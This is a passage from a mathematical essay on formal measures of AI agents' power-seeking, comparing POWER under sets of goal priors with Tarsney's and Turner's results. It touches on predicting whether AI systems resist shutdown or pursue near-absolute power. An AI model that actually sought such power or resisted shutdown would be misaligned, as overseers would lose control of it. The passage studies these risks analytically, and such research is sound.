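Multiplying all the rewards in a goal by ten doesn't change how the agent behaves, but it makes the goal count ten times as much in POWER. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to two goals. The first has a reward of 1 in OFF and 0 everywhere else, and the second has a reward of 0.1 in one of ON's places and 0 everywhere else. OFF then has POWER 0.5 and ON has POWER 0.05. If the observer rescales the second goal so that its reward is 1, both states have POWER 0.5. Multiplying a goal's rewards by c affects which state has more POWER in the same way as multiplying the goal's probability by c and then adjusting all the probabilities to sum to 1. A prior that gives every goal equal probability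 may therefore still favor some goals through the scale of their rewards.

Adding a constant to all of a goal's rewards is less harmful. It raises every state's payoff by the same amount, which moves the intervals but doesn't change the differences between states. Much of the width in the table comes from adding such constants.

Tarsney restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and says that this loses no generality. That is right for his purposes, because he asks how likely an agent is to prefer one situation to another, which doesn't depend on the scale of its utilities. The scale does matter for POWER, because POWER averages the amounts of utility.

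The obvious remedy is to rescale each goal so that its best state has reward 1 and its worst has reward 0. Constant goals drop out because they have no best or worst state. Suppose there are n states and the set contains every symmetric prior on the rescaled goals. By symmetry, the POWER of OFF is the average reward of a state picked at random, and the POWER of ON is the average of the larger reward in a pair picked at random. Both are smallest when one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, which gives 1/n for OFF and 2/n for ON. Both are largest when one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, which gives 1 − 1/n for OFF and 1 for ON, since every pair then contains a state with reward 1.

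With three states, the intervals are [1/3, 2/3] and [2/3, 1], which meet at a single point. With a hundred states, they are [0.01, 0.99] and [0.02, 1], so they still overlap almost entirely and rescaling has achieved very little. The result therefore depends on how many states the observer lists, including states that the agent can't reach from either OFF or ON. Tarsney's regularity condition would also need rewording, since the rescaled goals lie on the boundary of the space of rewards and have no volume in it.

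Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the problem by allowing only one kind of goal. They want a measure of human power that an AI system could be built to increase. Their goals are events, such as being in a certain place at a certain time, and the value of a goal is the probability that the event happens. No goal can be worth more than 1, so none can outweigh the others as what they call a "utility monster". The measure raises each probability to a fixed power, adds the results with equal weight, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

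Suppose a list has three goals for a fixed future time, which are to be in OFF, in ON's first place, or in ON's second place. An agent in OFF can fulfill one goal and scores 0 bits. An agent in ON can fulfill either of the other two and scores 1 bit. But if the list treats ON's two places as a single goal, "being in the right-hand room", the agent in ON also scores 0 bits. Counting goals equally still weights them, and the weights depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities.

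### Where to put the boundary

A more general objection is that the edge of any such set is as arbitrary as a single prior. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes this objection using an example from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single number seems right for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and defenders of credal sets conclude that you should have a range, say from 0.2 to 0.8. Carr asks what evidence could favor that range over 0.2 to 0.80001. An observer who sets ε at 0.10 will have the same difficulty explaining why it isn't 0.11.

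Carr considers several responses. One is to accept many different ranges as reasonable, but then many different single numbers could be reasonable too, which removes the reason for using ranges. Another is to use the full range from 0 to 1, but that would mean giving up almost all ordinary opinions. A third is to blur the edge of the set by giving some probabilities in it more weight than others. Carr replies that these weights would just be ordinary degrees of confidence about which probabilities the evidence supports. For POWER, an observer who weights the priors in the set and averages the results is back to using one prior, because by linearity the weighted average of a state's POWER over several priors equals its POWER under the weighted average of those priors.

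Carr notes that even Walley more or less conceded the point for sets meant to describe someone's beliefs completely. Walley mostly intended sets to record whatever part of a person's beliefs had been elicited so far.

Carr argues against the claim that the evidence requires a particular set. An observer can avoid that claim and report how the conclusion changes as the set grows. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) does this for an example in which experts agree on the mean of a prior but not on its spread. It treats the spread and the share of contamination as inputs and studies how the results vary with both. A "perfunctory" analysis would give only the overall range.

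For OFF and ON under ε-contamination of the uniform prior, the upper bound of OFF meets the lower bound of ON when

(1+ε)/2 = 2(1−ε)/3, that is, when ε = 1/7.

The threshold is 1/7, the same as for mixtures with the shutdown prior, because no prior raises OFF and lowers ON more than one that rewards only OFF. The observer can report that the intervals do not overlap for any share of doubt below 1/7, and let readers decide whether their own doubt is greater.

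This seems a good answer to the complaint about 0.10 and 0.11, but the observer still has to make an arbitrary choice of the prior in the middle. If ON has d more POWER than OFF under that prior, the intervals meet at ε = d/(1+d). This ε is 1/5 for fair-coin rewards, about 0.083 if each state independently has reward 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, and zero if all states share one draw.

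The kind of set matters as well. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* also describes the total variation class, which contains every prior that differs from the chosen one by at most ε in the probability of any event. To find a lower bound with ε = 0.1, shift a tenth of the probability from the goals with the highest payoffs to a goal with payoff 0. To find an upper bound, shift a tenth from the goals with the lowest payoffs to a goal with payoff 1. Starting from the uniform prior, where OFF's reward has density 1 and ON's larger reward has density 2v, this gives

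- OFF: from ∫₀^0.9 v dv = 0.405 to 0.1 + ∫_0.1^1 v dv = 0.595,
- ON: from ∫₀^√0.9 2v² dv ≈ 0.569 to 0.1 + ∫_√0.1^1 2v² dv ≈ 0.746.

These intervals overlap, while the contamination intervals for the same ε do not. They meet at ε ≈ 0.086 instead of 1/7. Reporting a set's size is therefore informative only if the report also names the central prior and the kind of set. Such a report is still more useful to the reader than a single POWER value, because it shows the choices behind it.

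### Doing without a goal prior

Another way to avoid these choices is to measure power without a goal prior. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) does this for a person who relies on an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman objects to POWER because it needs a prior, which critics of the power-seeking theorems consider the theorems' weak point, and because it doesn't separate control from luck. A state where the agent gets high reward whatever it does has high POWER, though the agent controls nothing there.

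The replacement starts from the futures that an agent can bring about, which are like the options defined earlier but also record the agent's actions. One position has at least as much power as another if its set of futures contains the other's, or equivalently, if the agent can do at least as well from the first position under every possible utility function. This is close to a comparison using the largest credal set, since the set of all priors includes, for each goal, a prior that assigns it probability 1. That set gave the uninformative interval [0,1], but it still allows some comparisons between states.

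Not many do. The order does not rank OFF against ON, because some goals favor one and some the other. Taken literally, it does not even rank the fork above OFF, although the agent can step from the fork into OFF or either of ON's places. This is because Oberman's records include the starting moment, and no future that begins in OFF contains a visit to the fork. Dropping the starting moment, as POWER does, puts the fork above OFF. The paper does not need this change, because it compares the same person in the same state at different levels of reliance on the advice.

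Oberman has to add a utility function and a baseline to get a number. A person's power is then the value they can guarantee by their own choices, whatever the AI system tells them, and Oberman measures their loss against what they could have attained without the system. In the paper's smallest example, a person left alone would do a worthwhile task in every round, and the worst advice is to do an easy, worthless one. A person who follows that advice in 30% of rounds can guarantee only 0.7 of the value they would have had alone.

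This makes sense for a person, who can judge the loss by their own goals. We have no such utility function for an AI agent with unknown goals, which is why Turner and colleagues averaged over goals. The prior-free approach also gives up any claim about what most goals would lead an agent to do. Oberman accepts this because the paper's argument needs only one narrow goal, the user's approval. Giving up that claim is harder for anyone who wants to predict how agents with unknown goals will behave. Tarsney argues that a notion of power derived from first principles alone will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict which situation an agent is likely to choose.

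## Comparing two actions: overlapping intervals and agreement among all priors

An observer who has chosen a credal set can compare two actions in two ways. The observer can calculate each action's interval separately and check whether the intervals overlap, or compare the actions under one prior at a time and check whether the result is always the same. If the set contains a single prior, both methods give the ordinary comparison of POWER. With more priors, the second method ranks many pairs that the first leaves unranked. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

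### Two orderings

Let a and b be actions available in the same state, with payoffs g_a and g_b. *Interval dominance* ranks a above b when

lower POWER of a > upper POWER of b,

so a's whole interval lies above b's. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who changed his mind about it after comments from Teddy Seidenfeld.

The *unanimous ordering* ranks a above b when the *lower difference* is positive:

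lower difference = the minimum of E_p[g_a − g_b] over all p in M.

This comparison takes the difference between the two actions' expectations under each prior, then finds the minimum across priors. If the credal set is thought of as a committee, a positive lower difference means that every member expects more from a than from b, and Bradley thinks any sensible rule must respect such agreement. In Walley's betting terms, as Troffaes explains, a person with these beliefs would pay something to have a instead of b. A lower difference of zero means only that the expectation for a is at least as high as for b under every prior, and that the two are equal or arbitrarily close under some priors.

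Interval dominance implies the unanimous ordering. Suppose that a's lower POWER exceeds b's upper POWER. Under any prior p in the set, a scores at least its lower POWER and b scores at most its upper POWER, so

E_p[g_a − g_b] ≥ lower POWER of a − upper POWER of b > 0.

This holds for every p, so the lower difference is positive.

The reverse implication fails, and the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7 gives a counterexample. The gamble that pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails has the interval [1.12, 2.8]. Troffaes also considers a gamble that pays 4.1 for heads and loses 0.3 on tails, which has the interval [0.932, 2.78]. The intervals overlap, so interval dominance does not rank the gambles. But the first gamble pays 0.1 less on heads and 0.3 more on tails, so its expected payoff is higher by 0.3 − 0.4h, where h is the probability of heads. This difference is at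 least 0.02 for every h in the range, so the first gamble has the higher expected payoff whichever probability is correct.

If a's POWER exceeds b's by at least D under every prior, then a's lower POWER is at least D above b's lower POWER, and the same holds for the upper bounds. So if one interval lies strictly inside the other, the priors must disagree about which action has more POWER. If both of a's bounds are higher but the intervals overlap, the bounds alone don't determine whether the priors agree.

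Checking whether all priors agree on two actions takes two linear programs, one in each direction, while computing the two intervals takes four. With many actions, the intervals take fewer calculations, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of actions. By Troffaes's count, ten actions need 20 calculations for interval dominance and 90 for all the pairwise differences.

### Two intervals of [0,1] and no disagreement

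OFF and ON are a more extreme case. When rewards are independent draws from one unknown distribution, both states have the interval [0,1]. Let x and y be the rewards of ON's two places and z the reward of OFF. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

Since x, y and z all have the same mean, taking expectations gives

POWER of ON − POWER of OFF = ½ · E|x − y|.

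The quantity E|x − y| is the mean absolute difference between two draws, a standard measure of spread. It can't be negative, so no prior in this set gives OFF more POWER than ON. For uniform rewards it is 1/3, so the gap is 1/6. The earlier upper bound on ON's POWER for a given mean m limits the gap to m(1−m), which is at most 1/4. The gap therefore lies between 0 and 1/4, whereas subtracting one interval from the other would give a range from −1 to 1.

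The formula also shows why an extra option is sometimes worth little. ON adds a choice between two places, and the value of that choice depends on how much the agent cares which one it gets. If all states have the same reward, the agent doesn't care and the gap is zero.

The lower difference is zero because the set includes priors under which every state is certain to have the same reward, so the agreement is only weak. The agreement becomes strict if the observer rules out near-certainty about rewards. For example, suppose each state independently has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p between 0.1 and 0.9. The intervals for OFF, [0.1, 0.9], and ON, [0.19, 0.99], overlap, but ON exceeds OFF by p(1−p), which is at least 0.09 for every prior in the set.

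The formula holds for every symmetric prior, including those with correlated rewards, because its derivation uses only the equality of the three means. The ceiling of 1/4, however, depends on independence. Suppose, for example, that exactly four of eight states have reward 1, the rest have 0, and every choice of four is equally likely. Two given states then have different rewards with probability 4/7, so the gap is 2/7, slightly more than 1/4.

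### How much doubt each ordering tolerates

The contamination sets from the previous section show how the two orderings come apart. Each prior in such a set gives weight 1−ε to the independent uniform prior and ε to some other prior q. The difference between ON and OFF is 1/6 under the uniform prior. If q can be any prior, the worst case is the goal that rewards only OFF, for which the difference is −1. The lower difference is therefore

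(1−ε)/6 − ε = (1−7ε)/6,

which is positive only when ε is below 1/7. That is also where the intervals meet, so interval dominance has the same threshold. The two orderings coincide here because a single prior gives ON its lower POWER and OFF its upper POWER. Whenever one prior does both, comparing the intervals loses nothing.

Now suppose that q must be symmetric. As the previous section showed, this doesn't change the intervals, so interval dominance still stops at ε = 1/7. But no symmetric q gives OFF more POWER than ON. At worst the two tie, so the lower difference is (1−ε)/6, which is positive for every ε below 1.

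| Share of doubt ε | OFF | ON | Lower difference, any q | Lower difference, symmetric q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.60, 0.70] | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | [0.25, 0.75] | [0.33, 0.83] | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | [0.05, 0.95] | [0.07, 0.97] | −0.88 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the two kinds of doubt give the same pair of intervals, but all the priors agree in only one case, so no formula that uses only the four bounds can be right in both. This is a second reason to keep the POWER values under each extreme point and not just the intervals.

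In the last row, all the priors agree even for an observer with 90% doubt, but only because the symmetry requirement has already removed every prior that could disagree. The agreement therefore depends on the decision to exclude priors such as the shutdown prior, and the ordering can't help with that decision. The margin is also tiny, and a unanimous ranking alone doesn't show its size.

### Unanimity against a majority vote

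Turner and colleagues instead let other priors outnumber the shutdown prior. The *orbit* of a prior is the set of all priors produced by shuffling the rewards among the states. State A has more POWER than state B "for most" priors if, in every orbit, at least as many priors give A strictly more POWER as give B strictly more.

The environment has eight states, so the orbit of the shutdown prior contains eight priors, each rewarding a different state and nothing else. Two of them reward states that ON gives access to and favor ON, one rewards OFF and favors OFF, and the other five favor neither because their rewarded states can't be reached from ON or OFF. Counting priors therefore ranks ON above OFF by two to one. If the credal set contains these eight priors, however, the lower difference is −1, and the one prior that favors OFF is enough to keep the unanimous ordering from ranking ON above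 OFF, so the two states are left unranked.

For any other starting prior, rearranging its rewards also produces at least as many priors under which ON has more POWER as priors under which OFF does. If OFF has more POWER under one of these priors, swapping the rewards of OFF and ON's first place gives a prior under which ON has more, because ON has a copy of OFF's option. The swap turns different priors into different priors, so each prior under which OFF has more POWER is matched with its own prior under which ON has more.

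For symmetric priors, there is no difference between voting and unanimity. Shuffling the rewards leaves such a prior unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the vote becomes a plain inequality, as Turner and colleagues note for independent, identically distributed rewards. Their theorem then gives weak unanimity, meaning that if one state has a copy of all the other's options, it has at least as much POWER under every symmetric prior. A copy is therefore enough to order the actions when each prior is symmetric, whereas in the second section, where only the set as a whole had to be symmetric, it was enough to order the bounds.

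The vote gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Thorstad develops this objection with the example of someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice. With blackmail and murder as additional options, some crime is the best choice under three quarters of the permutations. That does not make a decent person more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning don't select values by permuting them. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of AI systems that can learn values, even when their training is imperfect.

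This objection also applies to unanimity over symmetric priors, though not to unanimity over a broad set, which involves no counting. A symmetric prior makes a goal and all its permutations equally probable, and Thorstad denies that this holds for a well-trained agent. The strong agreement about ON and OFF therefore depends on the same assumption as the vote.

Unanimity has one advantage over majorities that doesn't depend on this dispute. If every prior puts OFF below the left-hand room and the left-hand room below ON, then every prior accepts the whole three-way order. Turner and colleagues point out that a majority for each comparison doesn't establish a majority for the whole order, because the two majorities may consist of different priors.

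### Relabeling the outcomes

Tarsney works with a different model that leads to a similar ordering. An agent goes through a finite series of choices and chance events to one of several final outcomes. Its goal is a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome, so a situation amounts to the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from it. The counterpart of POWER is the highest expected utility available in that set, averaged over the goal prior.

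One of his definitions of greater power, *permuted inclusion*, requires some relabeling of the outcomes to turn every lottery in the less powerful situation into a lottery in the more powerful one. ON and OFF meet this condition, because relabeling OFF as ON's first place turns OFF's only lottery into one of ON's.

Suppose situation s includes a relabeled copy of situation t. An agent with any utility function u can do at least as well in s as in the copy. The best it can do in the copy equals the best it could do in t if its utilities were rearranged to match the relabeling. Under a symmetric prior, the rearranged utilities are as probable as the original ones, so rearranging them doesn't change the average. The average for s is therefore at least the average for t. This holds for every symmetric prior, so permuted inclusion gives weak unanimity over all of them.

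It still leaves many pairs unranked, since most choices close off some possibilities and open others in ways that no relabeling can match.

### VETO and BOOST

Tarsney proves that some pairs must remain unranked however one defines power, as long as the definition has to fit every prior that meets his three ignorance conditions. The proof, his Proposition 5, compares two situations. With three outcomes, they are as follows:

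- VETO: the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other two each have probability 1/2.
- BOOST: the agent picks one outcome, which then has probability 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

Suppose two outcomes are good (utility 1) and one is worthless (utility 0), with each outcome equally likely to be the worthless one. In VETO, the agent rules out the worthless outcome and scores 1. In BOOST, it makes one good outcome more likely but can't rule out the worthless one, so it scores 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. Now suppose only one outcome is good. In VETO, the agent can get at best an even chance of that outcome, so it scores 1/2, while in BOOST it scores 3/5.

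Both priors are symmetric, and they rank the situations in opposite orders. Neither gives every region of utility functions positive probability, as required, but mixing either one with a 1% share of the independent uniform prior satisfies all three conditions without reversing its order. So no ranking of VETO and BOOST holds for every prior in the class. The orbit vote doesn't settle the ranking either, because each of these priors is the only member of its orbit, so the vote just reproduces that prior's ranking.

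The disagreement turns on the middle outcome. Let a ≥ b ≥ c be the utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes. VETO is worth (a + b)/2 and BOOST is worth (3a + b + c)/5, so

VETO − BOOST = (3b − a − 2c)/10.

With utility rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, VETO is better when the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. Over all symmetric priors, VETO's interval is [1/2, 1] and BOOST's is [3/5, 4/5]. The intervals alone show that the priors don't all favor the same action, because BOOST's lies inside VETO's.

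The conflict remains with more outcomes. With n outcomes, Tarsney's version of VETO rules out one and makes the other n − 1 equally likely, while BOOST gives one outcome probability 3/(n+2) and each of the others 1/(n+2). If only one of a hundred outcomes is good, BOOST gives the agent almost three times as much chance of getting it as VETO does. If only one is bad, VETO avoids it for certain, while BOOST leaves a chance of about 1%.

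A single number can still rank every pair of actions. Tarsney suggests finding the highest probability the agent can give each event (each set of outcomes) and averaging over all events. For three outcomes, VETO scores 11/16 and BOOST scores 13/20, so VETO ranks higher. But this average equals the counterpart of POWER under one particular prior, in which an independent fair coin flip makes each outcome good or worthless. The measure ranks every pair only because it uses a single prior, and an observer who expects the agent to be hard to please has no reason to accept that prior.

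### The likelier choice and the higher average

Tarsney's claim is about which situation an agent with random goals is likelier to choose, while POWER measures how much value such an agent would get on average. In the proof of Proposition 5, the likelier choice is also the one with higher POWER, because every agent makes the same choice under each prior. Under other priors, agents can be likelier to choose the situation with lower POWER.

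| Goal prior | VETO | BOOST | Chance that the agent picks VETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes good | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |
| One outcome good | 1/2 | 3/5 | 0 |
| One good with probability 0.6, two good with probability 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Independent uniform utilities | 5/8 | 3/5 | 2/3 |

In the third row, the agent is more likely to pick BOOST, but VETO has the higher average because agents with one good outcome gain only 1/10 by choosing BOOST, while the smaller group with two good outcomes gains 1/5 by choosing VETO. If θ is the probability that the agent has one good outcome, BOOST is the more likely choice when θ exceeds 1/2 but has the higher average only when θ exceeds 2/3.

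Permuted inclusion raises the same issue. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up and receive outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), or go down and choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two, so going down gives strictly more power by this definition. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down whenever it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely under a symmetric prior.

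Going down has the higher average utility. Let d be the distance between the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 gains d/6 by going up, and one that prefers outcome 2 gains d/3 by going down. Half the agents are of each kind, so going down is worth E[d]/12 more on average. This is positive under every prior that meets Tarsney's conditions, because if a symmetric prior always gave outcomes 1 and 2 the same utility, it would do so for all outcomes, which the conditions rule out. So going down has the higher average under every prior, even though neither choice is more likely under any of them. To recover a definite prediction about choice, Tarsney strengthens the definition by requiring the relabeled lotteries to lie in the interior of the larger set, which leaves room to improve on each of them in every direction.

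An action can also lead to a state with more POWER but be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with independent uniform rewards in which a very patient agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. Moving to the first state is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

Predicting whether an AI system will resist shutdown therefore requires the claim about choice, which a higher average doesn't establish. We need the average to measure what the system could accomplish. Credal sets can handle both, since the probability that one action is better than another is also linear in the prior and has its own lower and upper bounds.

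### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that can come close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power always gets its best outcome, so no situation can be worth more to it, whatever its goal. Absolute power therefore ranks at least as high as every alternative under every prior, symmetric or not, and the observer doesn't have to choose a credal set to make the comparison.

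Real agents would at best have something slightly less. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome with probability 1 − δ, and a failure might lead to the worst outcome. Its expected utility is at least (1−δ)a + δc, where a and c are again the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. BOOST is worth at most (4a + c)/5. The difference is at least

(1/5 − δ)(a − c),

so if δ is below 1/5, near-absolute power is better than BOOST for every goal except complete indifference.

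VETO is a harder case because an agent with two equally good outcomes already gets everything it wants there, and could lose up to δ by exchanging it for near-absolute power. The priors therefore don't all agree, though with δ = 0.01 no goal could lose more than 0.01, while an agent with one good outcome would gain 0.49. The difficulty arises because VETO lets the agent guarantee that a chosen outcome will not happen. Tarsney's stricter definitions place absolute power above any situation in which the agent can't make any event certain, apart from the trivial event that something happens. This condition holds in BOOST but not in VETO.

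The same numbers describe how much risk an agent would accept. In BOOST, even an agent that finds two of the three outcomes ideal would give up its position for a gamble between absolute power and its worst outcome if the chance of the worst outcome were below 1/5. An agent that finds only one outcome ideal would accept a risk of up to 2/5. In VETO, an agent that finds two outcomes ideal would accept no risk.

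One agent can have this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves the formal analysis to later work.

How often the exception applies depends on what future AI agents will be able to do. If they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most of them will find it tempting unless their prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require a very large sacrifice. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. In such a world, knowing that power is useful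 for most goals may help little in predicting what an agent will do.

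## Three or more actions: maximality and E-admissibility

If an agent has only two actions, the unanimous ordering either ranks one above the other or leaves the pair unranked. Most environments offer more than two, and an observer may want to know which of them seeks the most power. Under a single prior, that is the action with the highest POWER. Under a set of priors there may be no such action, and the two leading rules return a shortlist instead. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

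### Two ways to draw up a shortlist

*Maximality*, which Walley adopted in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, removes an action if some other action on the list outranks it in the unanimous ordering. Action a stays on the shortlist when, for every other action b,

the minimum of E_p[g_b − g_a] over all p in M is at most 0.

*E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed in 1974, keeps a when at least one prior p in M satisfies

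E_p[g_a] ≥ E_p[g_b] for every other action b.

If the credal set includes its limits, an action a is maximal when, for each rival, a does at least as well under some prior in the set. This can be a different prior for each rival. E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") requires a single prior under which a does at least as well as every rival. If the priors are thought of as members of a committee, an E-admissible action is some member's favorite, while a maximal action is one that the committee never unanimously rejects in favor of another.

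Troffaes proves that every E-admissible action is maximal. If a is optimal under a prior p in the set, then E_p[g_b − g_a] is at most 0 for every b, so its minimum over the set can't be positive. Every maximal action also survives interval dominance, because interval dominance implies the unanimous ordering. With only two actions, maximality and E-admissibility agree, because both require a prior under which a does at least as well as the other action.

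Both rules keep an option that ties for best under some prior. When rewards are independent draws from one unknown distribution, OFF never has more POWER than ON but ties with it under some priors, so both keep OFF. Troffaes first removes any option that another at least matches in every case and beats in at least one, but this does not remove OFF, because OFF does better under some goals. Bradley also removes an option if another has at least as high an expectation under every prior and a higher one under some. This removes OFF, which seems right, because otherwise a few extreme priors would be enough to keep it.

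Researchers have not settled on either rule. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives axioms for both and calls them "fundamentally different", and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still lists both among the main candidates.

### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes illustrates the rules with six bets on the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
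|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | drops | drops | drops |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keeps | keeps | drops |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | keeps | drops | drops |

Option 2 has the highest expected payoff when the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when it is above 2/3. Option 5 never has the highest expected payoff, but no single option is better than it throughout the range. Option 2 is better than option 5 only when the probability is below about 0.41, and option 3 is better than option 5 only when it is above 0.35. The worst-case rule, Gamma-maximin, chooses option 5, so its choice is not always E-admissible.

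### A third action beside VETO and BOOST

The same thing can happen with power. VETO and BOOST are worth 1 and 4/5 if two of the three outcomes are good, and 1/2 and 3/5 if only one is. Suppose the agent has a further action, SPLIT, which leads to VETO with chance 1/5 and to BOOST with chance 4/5, except that 5% of the time the agent loses control and each outcome has probability 1/3. SPLIT is then worth

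0.95 · (1/5 · 1 + 4/5 · 4/5) + 0.05 · 2/3 ≈ 0.83 if two outcomes are good,

0.95 · (1/5 · 1/2 + 4/5 · 3/5) + 0.05 · 1/3 ≈ 0.57 if one is good.

Let θ be the probability that only one outcome is good, and let the credal set contain a prior for every θ from 0 to 1. SPLIT has more POWER than BOOST when θ is below 0.49, and more than VETO when θ is above 0.71. Neither BOOST nor VETO has more POWER than SPLIT under every prior, so SPLIT is maximal. But these ranges don't overlap, so SPLIT doesn't have more POWER than both under any prior. It comes closest at θ = 2/3, where VETO and BOOST both have a POWER of 2/3 and SPLIT has 1/90 less.

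Adding more priors wouldn't give SPLIT the highest POWER. For any goal the agent might have, VETO and BOOST are each worth at least as much as a uniform lottery over the outcomes. SPLIT's POWER is a weighted average of these three values, so it can equal the higher of VETO's and BOOST's only if the agent is certain to value all the outcomes equally.

SPLIT would be E-admissible only if there were no risk of losing control, in which case it would tie with both rivals at θ = 2/3. It remains maximal until the risk exceeds 3/13 (about 23%), because above that level BOOST has more POWER under every prior.

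*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility, which lets the user set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility. A simple version for power would measure how far an action falls short of the top-ranked action under each prior, then take the smallest shortfall. For SPLIT, this is 2/9 of the risk of losing control, so it grows gradually as the risk rises.

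### The case for randomizing

An agent with a random device could take VETO with probability 1/5 and BOOST with probability 4/5. This mixture would give it SPLIT's chances without the risk of losing control. It would be worth 0.84 if two outcomes are good and 0.58 if one is, so it beats SPLIT under every prior in the set, though only by about 0.01. Similarly, Troffaes notes that choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands, against 2.35 for option 5. He suggests that we should perhaps not consider option 5 optimal.

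No mixture can beat an E-admissible action under every prior. If action a comes first under some prior, every action in the mixture scores at most as much as a under that prior, and so does their average. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the converse in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, for finitely many possibilities and a closed, convex set of priors. They show that an action that comes first under no prior loses, under every prior, to some mixture of actions that each come first under at least one. Under these conditions, E-admissibility therefore keeps exactly the actions that no mixture beats under every prior.

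This result requires the set of priors to include its limits. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which an option ties for first place under only one prior, at the edge of the set. If that prior is removed, the option never comes first, yet no mixture beats it under all the remaining priors.

If the observer adds every mixture of the available actions to the list, maximality also rules out SPLIT. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the list includes every mixture and the credal set is closed and convex. The dispute is therefore about lists that leave the mixtures out.

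Bradley sees no reason why unavailable options should count against an available one. Levi defends E-admissibility but agrees that the mixtures are often unavailable. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) reports that Walley thought it reasonable to assume that all mixtures are available. Levi objects that nobody could then face a choice between just two options.

This reply is even stronger when the observer is classifying actions rather than choosing one. An observer with a list of three actions wants to know how those three compare, and the agent may have no way to randomize between VETO and BOOST. Even if it can, it doesn't need to, because it knows its own goal. It can take VETO if two outcomes are good and BOOST if only one is, and in each case that action is better than the mixture. The mixture matters to someone who, like the observer, would have to act without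 knowing the goal.

Levi argues for E-admissibility without using mixtures, by comparing choice with belief. Just as we should never judge a proposition true if we have ruled it out as impossible, we should never accept an option if no probability we allow makes it the best. By the same reasoning, an observer should not name SPLIT as the most power-seeking action, because that would be false under every prior in the set.

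This argument seems sound, but it only concerns which action ranks first. The observer still can't say that VETO seeks more power than SPLIT, or that BOOST does, because each claim fails under some priors. E-admissibility is the right rule for asking which action might seek the most power, and maximality is the right rule for asking whether some listed action definitely seeks more power than a given one. SPLIT is not safe just because it isn't E-admissible, since under one prior it is only 1/90 below the highest-ranked action.

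### Why pairwise comparisons are not enough

Levi also objects that maximality ignores how much better or worse the options are. In his example, one gamble wins $55 in case A and loses $45 in case B, a second gamble does the reverse, and a third option pays nothing. Any probability of the two cases is allowed. At even odds each gamble has an expected gain of $5, and the third option doesn't have the highest expected gain at any odds. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, each has an expected loss of $5 at even odds, so the third option is best there. Maximality keeps all three options in both versions, while E-admissibility keeps the third option only in the second.

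Replacing SPLIT with an action called RANK gives the same contrast for power. Under RANK, the agent chooses the order of the three outcomes, which then have probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. RANK is worth 0.95 if two outcomes are good and 0.55 if one is.

| Action | Two good (θ = 0) | One good (θ = 1) | θ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VETO | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| BOOST | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| SPLIT | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.656 |
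| RANK | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.683 |

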